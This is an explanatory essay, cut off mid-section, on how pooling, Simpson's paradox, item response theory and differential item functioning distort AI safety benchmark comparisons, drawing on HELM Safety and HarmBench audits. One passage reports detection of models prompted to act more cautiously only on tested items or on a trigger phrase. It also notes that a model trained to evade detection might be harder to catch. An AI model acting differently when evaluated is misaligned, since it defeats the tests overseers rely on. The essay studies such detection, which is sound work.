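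Arenas, websites where people vote on the responses of anonymous models, can send different prompts to different models. In deployment logs, the prompts almost always differ between models. Some of the best public logs come from AI coding agents, which propose software changes on GitHub. A project's maintainers can merge or reject each proposal, called a pull request.

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged 53.8% of those that listed a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that did not. In the pooled data, human help seemed to lower the chance of success by 26 percentage points, but for most of the individual agents, maintainers merged pull requests with a co-author more often than those without one.

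| Agent | Share with a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Codex produced about 94% of the pull requests without a co-author, and maintainers merged most of them. The pooled comparison was therefore largely between Codex and the other four agents. Yu, Wang and colleagues call this a textbook Simpson's paradox, although the strict definition requires the pooled result to reverse within every agent, and it did not reverse within one of them.

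*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection to compare the agents. The agents did different mixes of work, with bug fixes making up 42% of Copilot's pull requests but 22% of Claude Code's. The type of work also affected the results, as maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. But this did not reverse the comparison between Codex and Devin. Codex's acceptance rate was 16 points higher overall and 37 points higher on bug fixes, but lower on software tests (59.6% against 64.7%). Different workloads probably explain little of Codex's overall lead.

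The choice of which pull requests to count seems to have mattered more. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licenses, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. This left 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's. Codex's merge rate is about 40 percentage points higher than Copilot's in the full collection, but 10 points higher in the filtered one.

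Changes in traffic can also distort a comparison of one system with its own past. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service whose success rate drops from 71.4% to 66.7%, even though the rate rose from 80% to 90% in one data center and from 50% to 55% in the other. The overall rate fell because the weaker data center's share of requests grew from 20 of 70 to 100 of 150. A developer who compares this month's unsafe responses with last month's could be misled in the same way if the users have changed.

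### When responses drop out of a shared test

Pooled accuracy can weight easy and hard questions differently for two models given the same test if one model skips some questions. Suppose a test has 800 easy and 200 hard questions. One model attempts them all and gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 86%. A second model is less accurate on both, at 92% and 40%, but it attempts all the easy questions and only 20 of the hard ones. It gets 744 of its 820 attempts right, or 90.7%, so it has the higher "accuracy when attempted".

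Counting every skipped question as wrong restores the equal weights and lowers the second model's score to 74.4%. But this gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a confident error. It is better to report the share of questions each model attempted alongside its accuracy.

Timeouts and responses that a judge model fails to score create the same problem if they happen more often on hard prompts. The evaluator can at least work out how much damage they might do. If a share $m$ of responses has no score and the rest are safe at rate $r$, the full rate must lie between

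$$(1-m)\,r \quad \text{and} \quad (1-m)\,r + m.$$

If 5% of results are unscored and 95% of the rest are safe, the overall safe rate is between 90.25% and 95.25%. That uncertainty could erase a two-point lead over a fully scored competitor. Yu, Wang and colleagues similarly had to decide how to treat 2,312 pull requests that were still open, and they counted them as not merged. Excluding them narrowed the pooled gap from 26.0 points to 21.5.

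### Scores whose denominator depends on the model

Some scores have unequal weights even when every model answers every item. One example is precision, the share of a filter's warnings that are correct. Suppose two filters, P and Q, screen the same 4,000 prompts in English and Thai, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in each language.

| | Correct warnings, English | Correct warnings, Thai | Overall precision |
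|---|---|---|---|
| Filter P | 90 of 100 (90%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 63% |
| Filter Q | 765 of 900 (85%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 81.5% |

Filter P is more precise in each language but less precise overall, because it issues most of its warnings in Thai, where both filters are less precise. Pooling can reverse a comparison of precision because the denominator is the number of warnings, which varies by filter, whereas the denominator of accuracy is the number of items, which is the same for every filter. Pooling can also reverse a comparison of F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of harmful prompts the filter catches).

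Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, studied a related problem in language models. A developer can calculate a ratio such as precision over the whole dataset, or calculate it for each example and average the results:

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i}{\sum_i y_i} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{y_i}.$$

The pooled ratio equals the average of the per-example ratios if every denominator $y_i$ is the same, as with accuracy, or if every ratio is the same. Otherwise they can differ, and Yuan and colleagues call the difference Simpson's bias. It matters in training because models usually learn from an average over examples, while developers report the score for the whole dataset. For yes-or-no tasks, Yuan and colleagues prove that averaging a smoothed F1 over individual examples gives a score that depends only on the number of errors, so a developer who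 trains for F1 this way is training for accuracy.

In one of their experiments, on recognizing paraphrases, the two versions of the score moved in opposite directions in 59 of 115 training steps. In machine translation, they did so in 77 of 195 sampled steps. These counts may exaggerate the problem, since the changes from one step to the next are small and noisy. The trained models differed less, with those trained on the averaged score scoring 0.5 to 3.5 F1 points lower than those trained with a standard method.

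### Which figure to trust

When pooled and split results disagree, you can't tell from the numbers alone which to act on. *Causal inference*, a book review, describes a drug trial in which patients who took the drug survived less often overall, but more often among both men and women. It then keeps the same numbers but relabels the two groups as patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment. The split figures are right when the groups are men and women, and the drug works, but when the groups are based on blood pressure, the pooled figures are right and the drug does harm.

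Whether to compare within groups depends on what causes what. A drug can't change a patient's sex, but sex may affect both who takes the drug and who survives. Sex is then a confounder, and the analyst should compare patients of the same sex. Blood pressure after treatment is a mediator, meaning that the drug affects survival partly by changing it. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would remove that part of the drug's effect.

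Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that an analyst estimating the effect of a choice should split the data by a variable if the choice does not affect that variable and splitting blocks every non-causal connection between the choice and the outcome. He also gives a causal version of the equal-weights result, in which an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups.

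For Models A and B, the action is choosing a model and the subgroups are the kinds of prompt. Suppose the operator sends suspicious requests to A because A handles them better. The kind of prompt is then a confounder, and the operator should trust the separate figures for each kind of prompt, which favor A. Suppose instead that A's playful style leads users to try to break it, and that this is why 80% of its traffic is adversarial. The kind of prompt is then a mediator, and an operator who replaces B with A should expect the share of safe responses to fall from 95.2% to 83.8%, even though A handles each kind of prompt better.

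The right figure also depends on the question. At Berkeley, an applicant's sex probably influenced their choice of department, which makes the department a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that splitting by department was still right because the question was whether departments treated men and women differently, not why men and women applied to different departments. For the same reason, a developer who wants to know which model handles a given prompt better should use the split figures, regardless of how the traffic arose. Someone who only wants to know how many unsafe responses users received last month can use the pooled figure without any causal theory.

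Subgroups based on a model's own behavior need particular care. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, a US college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but the average fell within each group of students with the same school grades. Schools probably began grading more generously, so the best B students became A− students, which lowered the average in both groups. An evaluator would have the same problem when comparing two models only on responses that the judge labeled "partly compliant". A model that improved by turning its worst fully compliant responses into partly compliant ones could look worse in that group as a result.

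Splitting the data once may not be enough. Yu, Wang and colleagues then compared pull requests within the same software projects, and Devin's 33.5-point advantage for co-authored work shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's was still 36.2 points. It fell to 24.4 when they adjusted for the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in each pull request, and to 4.8 when they left out pull requests with a single commit. Only 38 of Copilot's remaining pull requests had no co-author, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of 10 or 15 points. The number of commits may also be a mediator. If a human co-author helps by adding commits to an unfinished draft, adjusting for commits removes some of the benefit the analysis was meant to measure.

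Pearl shows that in principle each additional variable can reverse the result again, so an analyst who tries enough ways of splitting the data is likely to find a reversal somewhere. Many such reversals will be the same finding under different labels. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, found that 20% to 48% of the reversals in their real datasets were redundant.

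### Masking a bad subgroup

A shared benchmark rules out a reversal, but its average can still hide a subgroup in which a model does badly. This is masking, and it needs only one model. The limit on a subgroup's failure rate, introduced earlier, comes from splitting the overall rate $F$ into the rate $f_g$ in the subgroup and the rate $f_{\text{rest}}$ everywhere else:

$$F = w_g f_g + (1-w_g)\, f_{\text{rest}} \;\ge\; w_g f_g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f_g \le \frac{F}{w_g}.$$

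A model that fails on 1% of inputs overall can fail on 50% of the inputs in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the total. Out of a million requests, 20,000 would belong to that subgroup, and all 10,000 failures could be among them.

If a model scores 99% overall, its failure rate on a subgroup that makes up 2% of inputs can be as high as 50%, but only if it never fails on other inputs. If it fails on 0.5% of the other inputs, its failure rate on the subgroup is 25.5%, which is still bad and can't be seen from the overall score.

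Reporting a subgroup's results separately helps only if the subgroup has enough prompts. In a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, a 2% subgroup has 20. If the model fails on 10 of them, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If it fails on none, the true rate could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Averages can hide small groups of people in the same way. *MixDPO (2026)* examined how strongly a trained model favored the responses that different people preferred. The fit tended to be worse for people from education groups with few members in the data, and these groups barely affected the average because they supplied few comparisons. Aggregation can also make two models look more alike than they are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences (2026)* separated each model's preferences into several rankings and found pairs of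 models whose overall rankings were similar even though some of the underlying ones disagreed.

Researchers sometimes use the term Simpson's paradox for masking, in which harm in some contexts disappears in the average. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics (2026)* tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts, bias got significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, apply "Simpson's paradox" both to imbalanced groups and to effects that differ between subgroups. The difference between masking and a reversal matters because weighting subgroups the same way for two models can undo a reversal, but a small subgroup can stay hidden under any weights that keep it small.

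### Correlations across models

The same problem affects correlations. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson found that literacy was higher in US states where immigrants made up more of the population, even though immigrants were on average less literate than other residents, as Charpentier recounts. Both can be true if immigrants tended to settle in states where the other residents were more literate. Inferring from the state figures that immigrants were more literate would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing a conclusion about individuals from a relation between groups.

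AI models also come in groups, since developers release them in families. Here are nine invented models from three families, with their scores on a safety benchmark and their rates of safe responses in deployment.

| Family | Benchmark scores | Safe responses in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 72, 74 | 84%, 82%, 80% |
| 2 | 80, 82, 84 | 90%, 88%, 86% |
| 3 | 90, 92, 94 | 96%, 94%, 92% |

Within each of the three families, the correlation is −1. Across all nine models it is 0.87, which looks like strong support for the benchmark. If someone published only the three family averages, the correlation would be +1.

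The sign of a correlation depends on a sum of products, which splits into a part between families and a part within them:

$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y) = \sum_f n_f(\bar x_f-\bar x)(\bar y_f-\bar y) + \sum_f \sum_{i\in f}(x_i-\bar x_f)(y_i-\bar y_f).$$

Here $x$ is the benchmark score, $y$ is the deployment rate, and $n_f$ is the number of models in family $f$. The between-family part is 360 and the within-family part is −24, so the large differences between families outweigh the pattern within each family.

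A buyer choosing between families 1 and 3 would do well to follow the benchmark, but within family 3, the lower-scoring of two versions would be the better choice. A pattern like this could arise if some developers are more careful about safety in general, but each new version fits the benchmark more closely at the expense of other behavior.

The pattern within one family isn't enough to predict results in another, because the families start from different levels. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute (2025)* built a similar dataset about students, in which studying more went with higher grades overall (a correlation of 0.63) but with lower grades within each group (about −0.96). Language models shown examples from one group made especially poor predictions for another, although the relation between study and grades was nearly the same in both.

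A correlation across models may not hold when one model changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a made-up study of coffee and test performance. People who drink more coffee score higher because they tend to be more educated, but each person does slightly worse after an extra cup. Similarly, a developer may see that models with higher benchmark scores behave more safely, and then train one model to raise its score. The correlation across models doesn't show whether that training made the model safer. To find out, the developer has to test the model's behavior outside the benchmark before and after the training.

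## Item-level audits of safety benchmarks

Checking which benchmark items each model passed takes less time and money than testing the models' behavior outside the benchmark. If all the items depend on the same tendency, one score can summarize them. Otherwise, two models can reach the same score for different reasons.

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, releases a score for every response, which makes item-level audits possible. It uses five datasets (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*, 2024). BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt harmful requests, and AnthropicRedTeam uses prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process. HarmBench covers harms from harassment to chemical weapons. Two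 judge models grade the responses on every dataset except BBQ, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the five dataset scores.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results of six models from 2025.

| Model | Average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
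| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

GPT-5's average is 14.4 points higher than Grok-4's, and HarmBench accounts for 11.6 of those points. On each of the other datasets, all six models are within 8 points of one another.

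A dataset is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit by Stewart, Botter and colleagues, found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest in a later HELM release with 81 models. The rate on HarmBench was 67%. Saturated datasets can still expose an unusually bad model, but they can't rank good ones. Including them in an aggregate score also dilutes the results from HarmBench, the only one of the four that can rank good models.

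According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, HELM's version of HarmBench sends each harmful request directly, whereas the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests and grades responses with a different classifier. Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models on a version with adversarial suffixes, strings of gibberish that can make a model comply. Scores fell by 26% on average, but some models lost far more than others. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the direct requests (0.898 against 0.849) but lower on the attacks (0.602 against 0.765).

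### When an item works the same way for two groups

Suppose two models from different developers have the same tendency to refuse harmful requests. If an item measures only that tendency, both models should have the same chance of passing it. This is measurement invariance, which BMI lacks across ethnic groups. In symbols, with $\theta$ for a model's standing on the construct and $g$ for its group,

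$$P(\text{pass} \mid \theta, g) = P(\text{pass} \mid \theta).$$

Psychometricians call $\theta$ "ability" even when, as here, it is closer to a disposition. The groups could be developers, languages, or any other division that should make no difference once ability is equal.

Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly, so researchers estimate it with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each response from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter version, or 2PL, is

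$$P(\text{pass} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. For an item with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.5, a model with ability 1 passes with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.75})$, or 68%. If the same item has a difficulty of 1.5 for another developer's models, one of those models with ability 1 has a 32% chance of passing, which is 36 points lower even though the two models are equally good at refusing.

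Psychometricians distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural invariance** requires the same items to reflect the same constructs in every group.
- **Metric invariance** also requires equal discriminations, so that a given rise in ability has the same effect on the log-odds of passing in each group.
- **Scalar invariance** also requires equal difficulties. Only at this level do equally able models have equal chances on every item, which is what a fair comparison of group averages needs.

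The item in the example meets the metric condition, because its discrimination is 1.5 for both groups, but fails the scalar one.

The 2PL also explains why saturated items are nearly useless for ranking. An item gives $a^2 P(1-P)$ units of statistical information about ability, where $a$ is its discrimination and $P$ is the model's chance of passing it. With a discrimination of 1, an item gives 0.25 units when the model has a 50% chance of passing and 0.02 when the chance is 98%, so it takes about 13 items of the second kind to match one of the first.

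Software estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that best fit the table of passes and failures. School tests have thousands of test-takers, but AI benchmarks often have more items than models, and if an item happens to separate the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested how much this matters by fitting the 2PL separately to two halves of their models. The 25 HarmBench items with the highest discriminations in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised the figure to 76%.

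### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on one item, where groups of equal ability have different chances of passing. The most common test for it comes from medicine. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to exam questions. It works as follows:

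1. Estimate each model's ability, from its total score or from an IRT model.
2. Sort the models into bands of similar ability.
3. In each band $s$, count the passes and failures on the item: $A_s$ and $B_s$ for the first group, $C_s$ and $D_s$ for the second, with $N_s$ models in total.
4. Combine the bands into one odds ratio,
$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}.$$
5. Compare the result with what chance alone would produce. A ratio of 1 means no DIF.

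Here is an invented item with 30 models from each of two developers.

| Ability band | Developer P passes | Developer Q passes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Middle | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| High | 10 of 15 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| All | 15 of 30 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

P's models do worse than Q's in every band, and the overall pass rates match only because more of P's models are in the high band, the same kind of imbalance that produces Simpson's paradox. The odds ratio is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 1.8 + 1.0) = 1.8 / 3.8 = 0.47, so at equal ability, the odds that one of P's models passes are about half the odds for one of Q's.

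The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large US testing organization, multiplies the logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 and sorts questions into three categories by the size and statistical significance of the result (Zieky, 2003, *A DIF Primer*). Category A questions have an absolute value below 1 or not significantly different from zero. Category C questions have an absolute value of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1, and category B contains the rest. ETS uses category C questions only when the test needs them and reviewers judge that the difference is not unfair.

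The invented item has a value of 1.76, large enough for category C. But with 60 models, a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.4, so chance could easily explain the gap. Even large samples don't guarantee detection. In *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, Zwick (2012) found that the category C rule often misses DIF.

A difference in raw pass rates is a poor guide to DIF. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, analyzes a 31-question mathematics test taken by 1,500 students. On one question, male students did 5.9 points better than female students, but after matching on total score, the odds ratio was only 1.10. On another, female students did only 3.1 points better, but the matched difference was large enough for category B.

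The DIF test depends on the quality of the matching. If every question were biased against one group, matching on the total score would hide the bias, because that group's totals would be too low as well. Matching can also create DIF in fair questions. In Zieky's example, a mathematics test has many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Students with equal totals are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so the geometry questions can show DIF.

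### One dimension or three in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues examined whether HarmBench measures a single attribute, which they call harmful refusal. They used the HELM results of 81 models on 398 items and counted an item as passed only if both judges gave the response a perfect score. The set has 199 standard items that ask for something harmful outright, 99 contextual items that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items that ask for protected text, such as a passage from a book.

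If one tendency explains the results, an IRT model with one ability per AI model should predict them about as well as one with several. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each IRT model to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this for five splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the IRT model assigned to the actual response. The last column below converts log-loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability.

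| IRT model | Dimensions | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch (equal discriminations) | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| 3PL (2PL with a minimum pass chance for each item) | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| 2PL, any item on any dimension | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
| 2PL, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| 2PL, one dimension per harm domain | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

A three-dimensional model beat the best one-dimensional model in all five splits. Seven dimensions did slightly better than three, but Stewart and colleagues prefer three because the extra four add many parameters for very little accuracy. The evidence against one dimension is stronger than the evidence for any particular higher number.

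The one-dimensional 2PL did worse than the Rasch model, which is a special case of it, apparently because of the 2PL's extra parameters. This is a risk with so few models, so the Rasch model's 0.322 is a fairer figure for one dimension than the 2PL's 0.470.

Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.634. The best one-dimensional model still reduces that loss by about five-sixths as much as a three-dimensional model does. In Stanford AIMS Lab's own analysis of the HELM data, a one-dimensional Rasch model was given a random pass and a random failure from the held-out responses, and it assigned the pass a higher probability 92% of the time. A single HarmBench score therefore ranks models fairly well, but it mixes at least two attributes that can differ within one model.

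Copyright is the clearest case. Ability on standard items correlates at 0.785 with ability on contextual items, but only at 0.451 with ability on copyright items. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training. A model can pass either by refusing to reproduce the text or because it never memorized it.

Copyright items make up a quarter of the test, so models with the same score can behave very differently. A model that refused all 298 other requests but reproduced every protected text would score 75%. A model that passed every copyright item only because it had memorized none of the texts would get the same score if it complied with 100 of the other requests. A company worried about copyright lawsuits and one worried about chemical weapons should choose different models.

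Without the copyright items, separating standard from contextual requests still lowered the log-loss, but by much less, from 0.293 to 0.278. The one-dimensional baseline was a 2PL model, and a Rasch or 3PL baseline might have narrowed the gap further.

### Thirteen items that differ by developer

Stewart and colleagues then tested for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. With 398 items, an ordinary 5% cutoff would produce about 20 false alarms. To avoid this, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no DIF, recorded the largest statistic in each set, and flagged only the items whose statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums.

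Thirteen items passed this strict cutoff when Stewart and colleagues matched models on overall ability, but only one did when they matched models on ability within each item type. A second method, logistic regression, flagged 17 items with overall matching and 2 with matching by type.

Zieky's geometry example offers an explanation. Two models with the same overall HarmBench ability may handle copyright differently, so a copyright item can show differential item functioning (DIF) simply because the models were matched only on overall ability. In that case, the problem is the use of a single score, and the items may be fine.

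But matching by type can also hide real differences between developers. If one developer trained its models to be especially strict about copyright, they would pass more copyright items than the other developer's models. The estimate of copyright ability comes from those same items, so it would rise too. The test would then compare strict models only with equally strict ones and find no difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't treat the lack of flags as evidence that the developers' models behave alike.

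Some of the original signal also remains. At the ordinary 5% cutoff, 94 items differed between the developers with overall matching and 50 with matching by type, compared with about 20 expected by chance. When Stewart and colleagues matched by harm domain instead, two cybercrime items still passed the strict cutoff.

The audit also compared 48 closed models with 33 that were mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Their average pass rates were 78% and 51%, yet no item met the strict cutoff for DIF. Two groups can differ widely in average safety even when the items work the same way for both. The test may also have missed some DIF because it had few models.

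Models from one developer are not independent test-takers, which may inflate the DIF between developers. The two judge models could have their own biases. Requiring a perfect score treats a slightly flawed response the same as a dangerous one. Both DIF tests are designed to detect items that favor one developer at every level of ability, so they could miss an item that favors one developer's weaker models and the other's stronger ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes a version of logistic regression that also tests for this pattern.

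### Eight benchmarks that do not measure one thing

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked a similar question about a suite of eight benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. They collected responses from up to 192 models and fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave each model up to eight ability estimates. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities.

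One factor explains 47% of the variation between models, two explain 69%, and three explain 77%. The table shows which factor each benchmark belongs to in the three-factor solution.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Scored by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harm | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harm | Fine-tuned LLM | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harm | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
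| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harm | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harm | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

Model abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks are close to interchangeable. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and abilities on it correlate negatively with abilities on the other two (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

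These results count against using a simple average over safety benchmarks. With accurate judges, a model that refused every request would score 100% on the five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across the six. A developer could therefore raise the average by making a model less useful. The average also counts one behavior several times, because several of the benchmarks test nearly the same thing.

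An average of safety benchmarks can become more coherent without becoming better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and tried to recover the models' ranking from 25 well-chosen items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusing raised a model's score on all three benchmarks. But the reversed average measures strictness, which few users want for its own sake, and rewards a model for refusing harmless requests.

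The factor names may be misleading. The five benchmarks intended to test refusal of harmful requests are spread over all three factors, so a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what its scores have in common with those of other benchmarks. The factors also correspond to scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the first factor use a language model as the judge, and both in the third use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the response. Some apparent differences in behavior may therefore be differences in grading. Grading is less likely to explain the negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, which appears among benchmarks that all use language models as judges. Scoring the same responses with several methods would help distinguish differences in behavior from differences in grading.

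The number of factors is also uncertain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a second analysis on individual items instead of benchmark abilities, and two dimensions scored better than three on one common criterion. They are confident only that there are at least two abilities.

### Does one model's pattern fit its score?

Models with similar abilities can still behave differently on individual items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models, out of 8,911, that a 40-item test could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement is noise, because models don't always reproduce their own results. When the researchers collected responses again, a model's score typically changed on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer and on 25% in TruthfulQA, where the grading is very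 sensitive to wording.

Person-fit statistics check whether one model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible given its ability. If $x_j$ is 1 when the model passes item $j$ and 0 when it fails, and $P_j$ is the chance of passing predicted by the IRT model, the log-probability of the whole pattern is

$$l = \sum_j \left[ x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j) \right].$$

The statistic $l_z$ is $l$ minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. A very negative value means that the pattern is surprising.

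A model might be expected to have a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones, where all four items have equal discriminations. If it passes the easy items and fails the hard ones, $l_z$ is 0.7. If it does the opposite, its score is still 50%, but $l_z$ is −6.0. Something other than ordinary refusal ability must explain the second pattern, such as memorized answers to the hard items or a gap in training on the subject of the easy ones. Model B from the first section, which failed half of all self-harm prompts and nothing else, could also have a negative $l_z$ if most other models found those prompts easy.

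Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models behave more cautiously during a test. A cutoff that flagged 10% of ordinary models caught 90% of runs where the extra caution covered only the model's weakest harm category, 97% where it depended on a trigger phrase, and 35% where it covered every item. Caution on every item is harder to detect because it makes the model look like an ordinary one with higher ability.

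A flag is a reason to examine a model more closely, but many flags will be false. If 5 models in 100 behaved selectively and the cutoff caught all of them, it would also wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the other 95. The experiments used models that followed a prompt, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

### Where the two audits disagree

Stewart and colleagues conclude that one dimension is too few for HarmBench, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assign it a single ability. The two studies used different data, and only one of them directly tested whether one dimension is enough, so they conflict less than they appear to.

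| | Stewart and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench items | 398, of which 199 are standard | 296, of which 196 are standard |
| Passing an item | Perfect score from two LLM judges | Verdict of an LLM judge |
| Models | 81 | Up to 192 |
| One dimension in HarmBench | Tested and rejected | Assumed |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include nearly all the standard items but only 100 others, while Stewart and colleagues include 199 others. The count suggests that the missing items are the copyright ones. If so, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data lacked the main source of a separate dimension and kept only the distinction between standard and contextual requests, which improved predictions only slightly in Stewart and colleagues' study.

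Each study also assumed one dimension for a different purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed one number per benchmark to compare eight benchmarks, and a modest second dimension within HarmBench would not change its 0.89 correlation with SORRY-Bench much. A second dimension would matter more for person-fit, because a model that is strict on direct requests and lax on contextual ones might look suspicious under a one-dimensional IRT model only because it has two different abilities. Their person-fit test avoided most of this risk by using only standard items.

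The analyses also used different groups of models. A dimension appears in the data only if models vary along it, so a group of models that all handle copyright alike would make HarmBench look more one-dimensional than a more varied group would. Settling the disagreement would require fitting both kinds of IRT model to each group, using the same items and judges.

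## Do test items behave alike across model families, languages and prompts?

Stewart and colleagues searched for HarmBench items that favor one developer, but they had only 32 models and did not measure how such items affect rankings. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning have results from thousands of models, enough for researchers to drop the items that favor some model families and see which comparisons change. Researchers have also begun to treat languages, prompt formats, and even students and chatbots as groups in the same kind of analysis.

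### Close rankings between model families

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined five benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The models came from five open-weight families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi), and many were modified versions uploaded by others.

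For item $i$, model $m$ and family $f$, they modeled the chance $P$ of a correct answer as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{if}.$$

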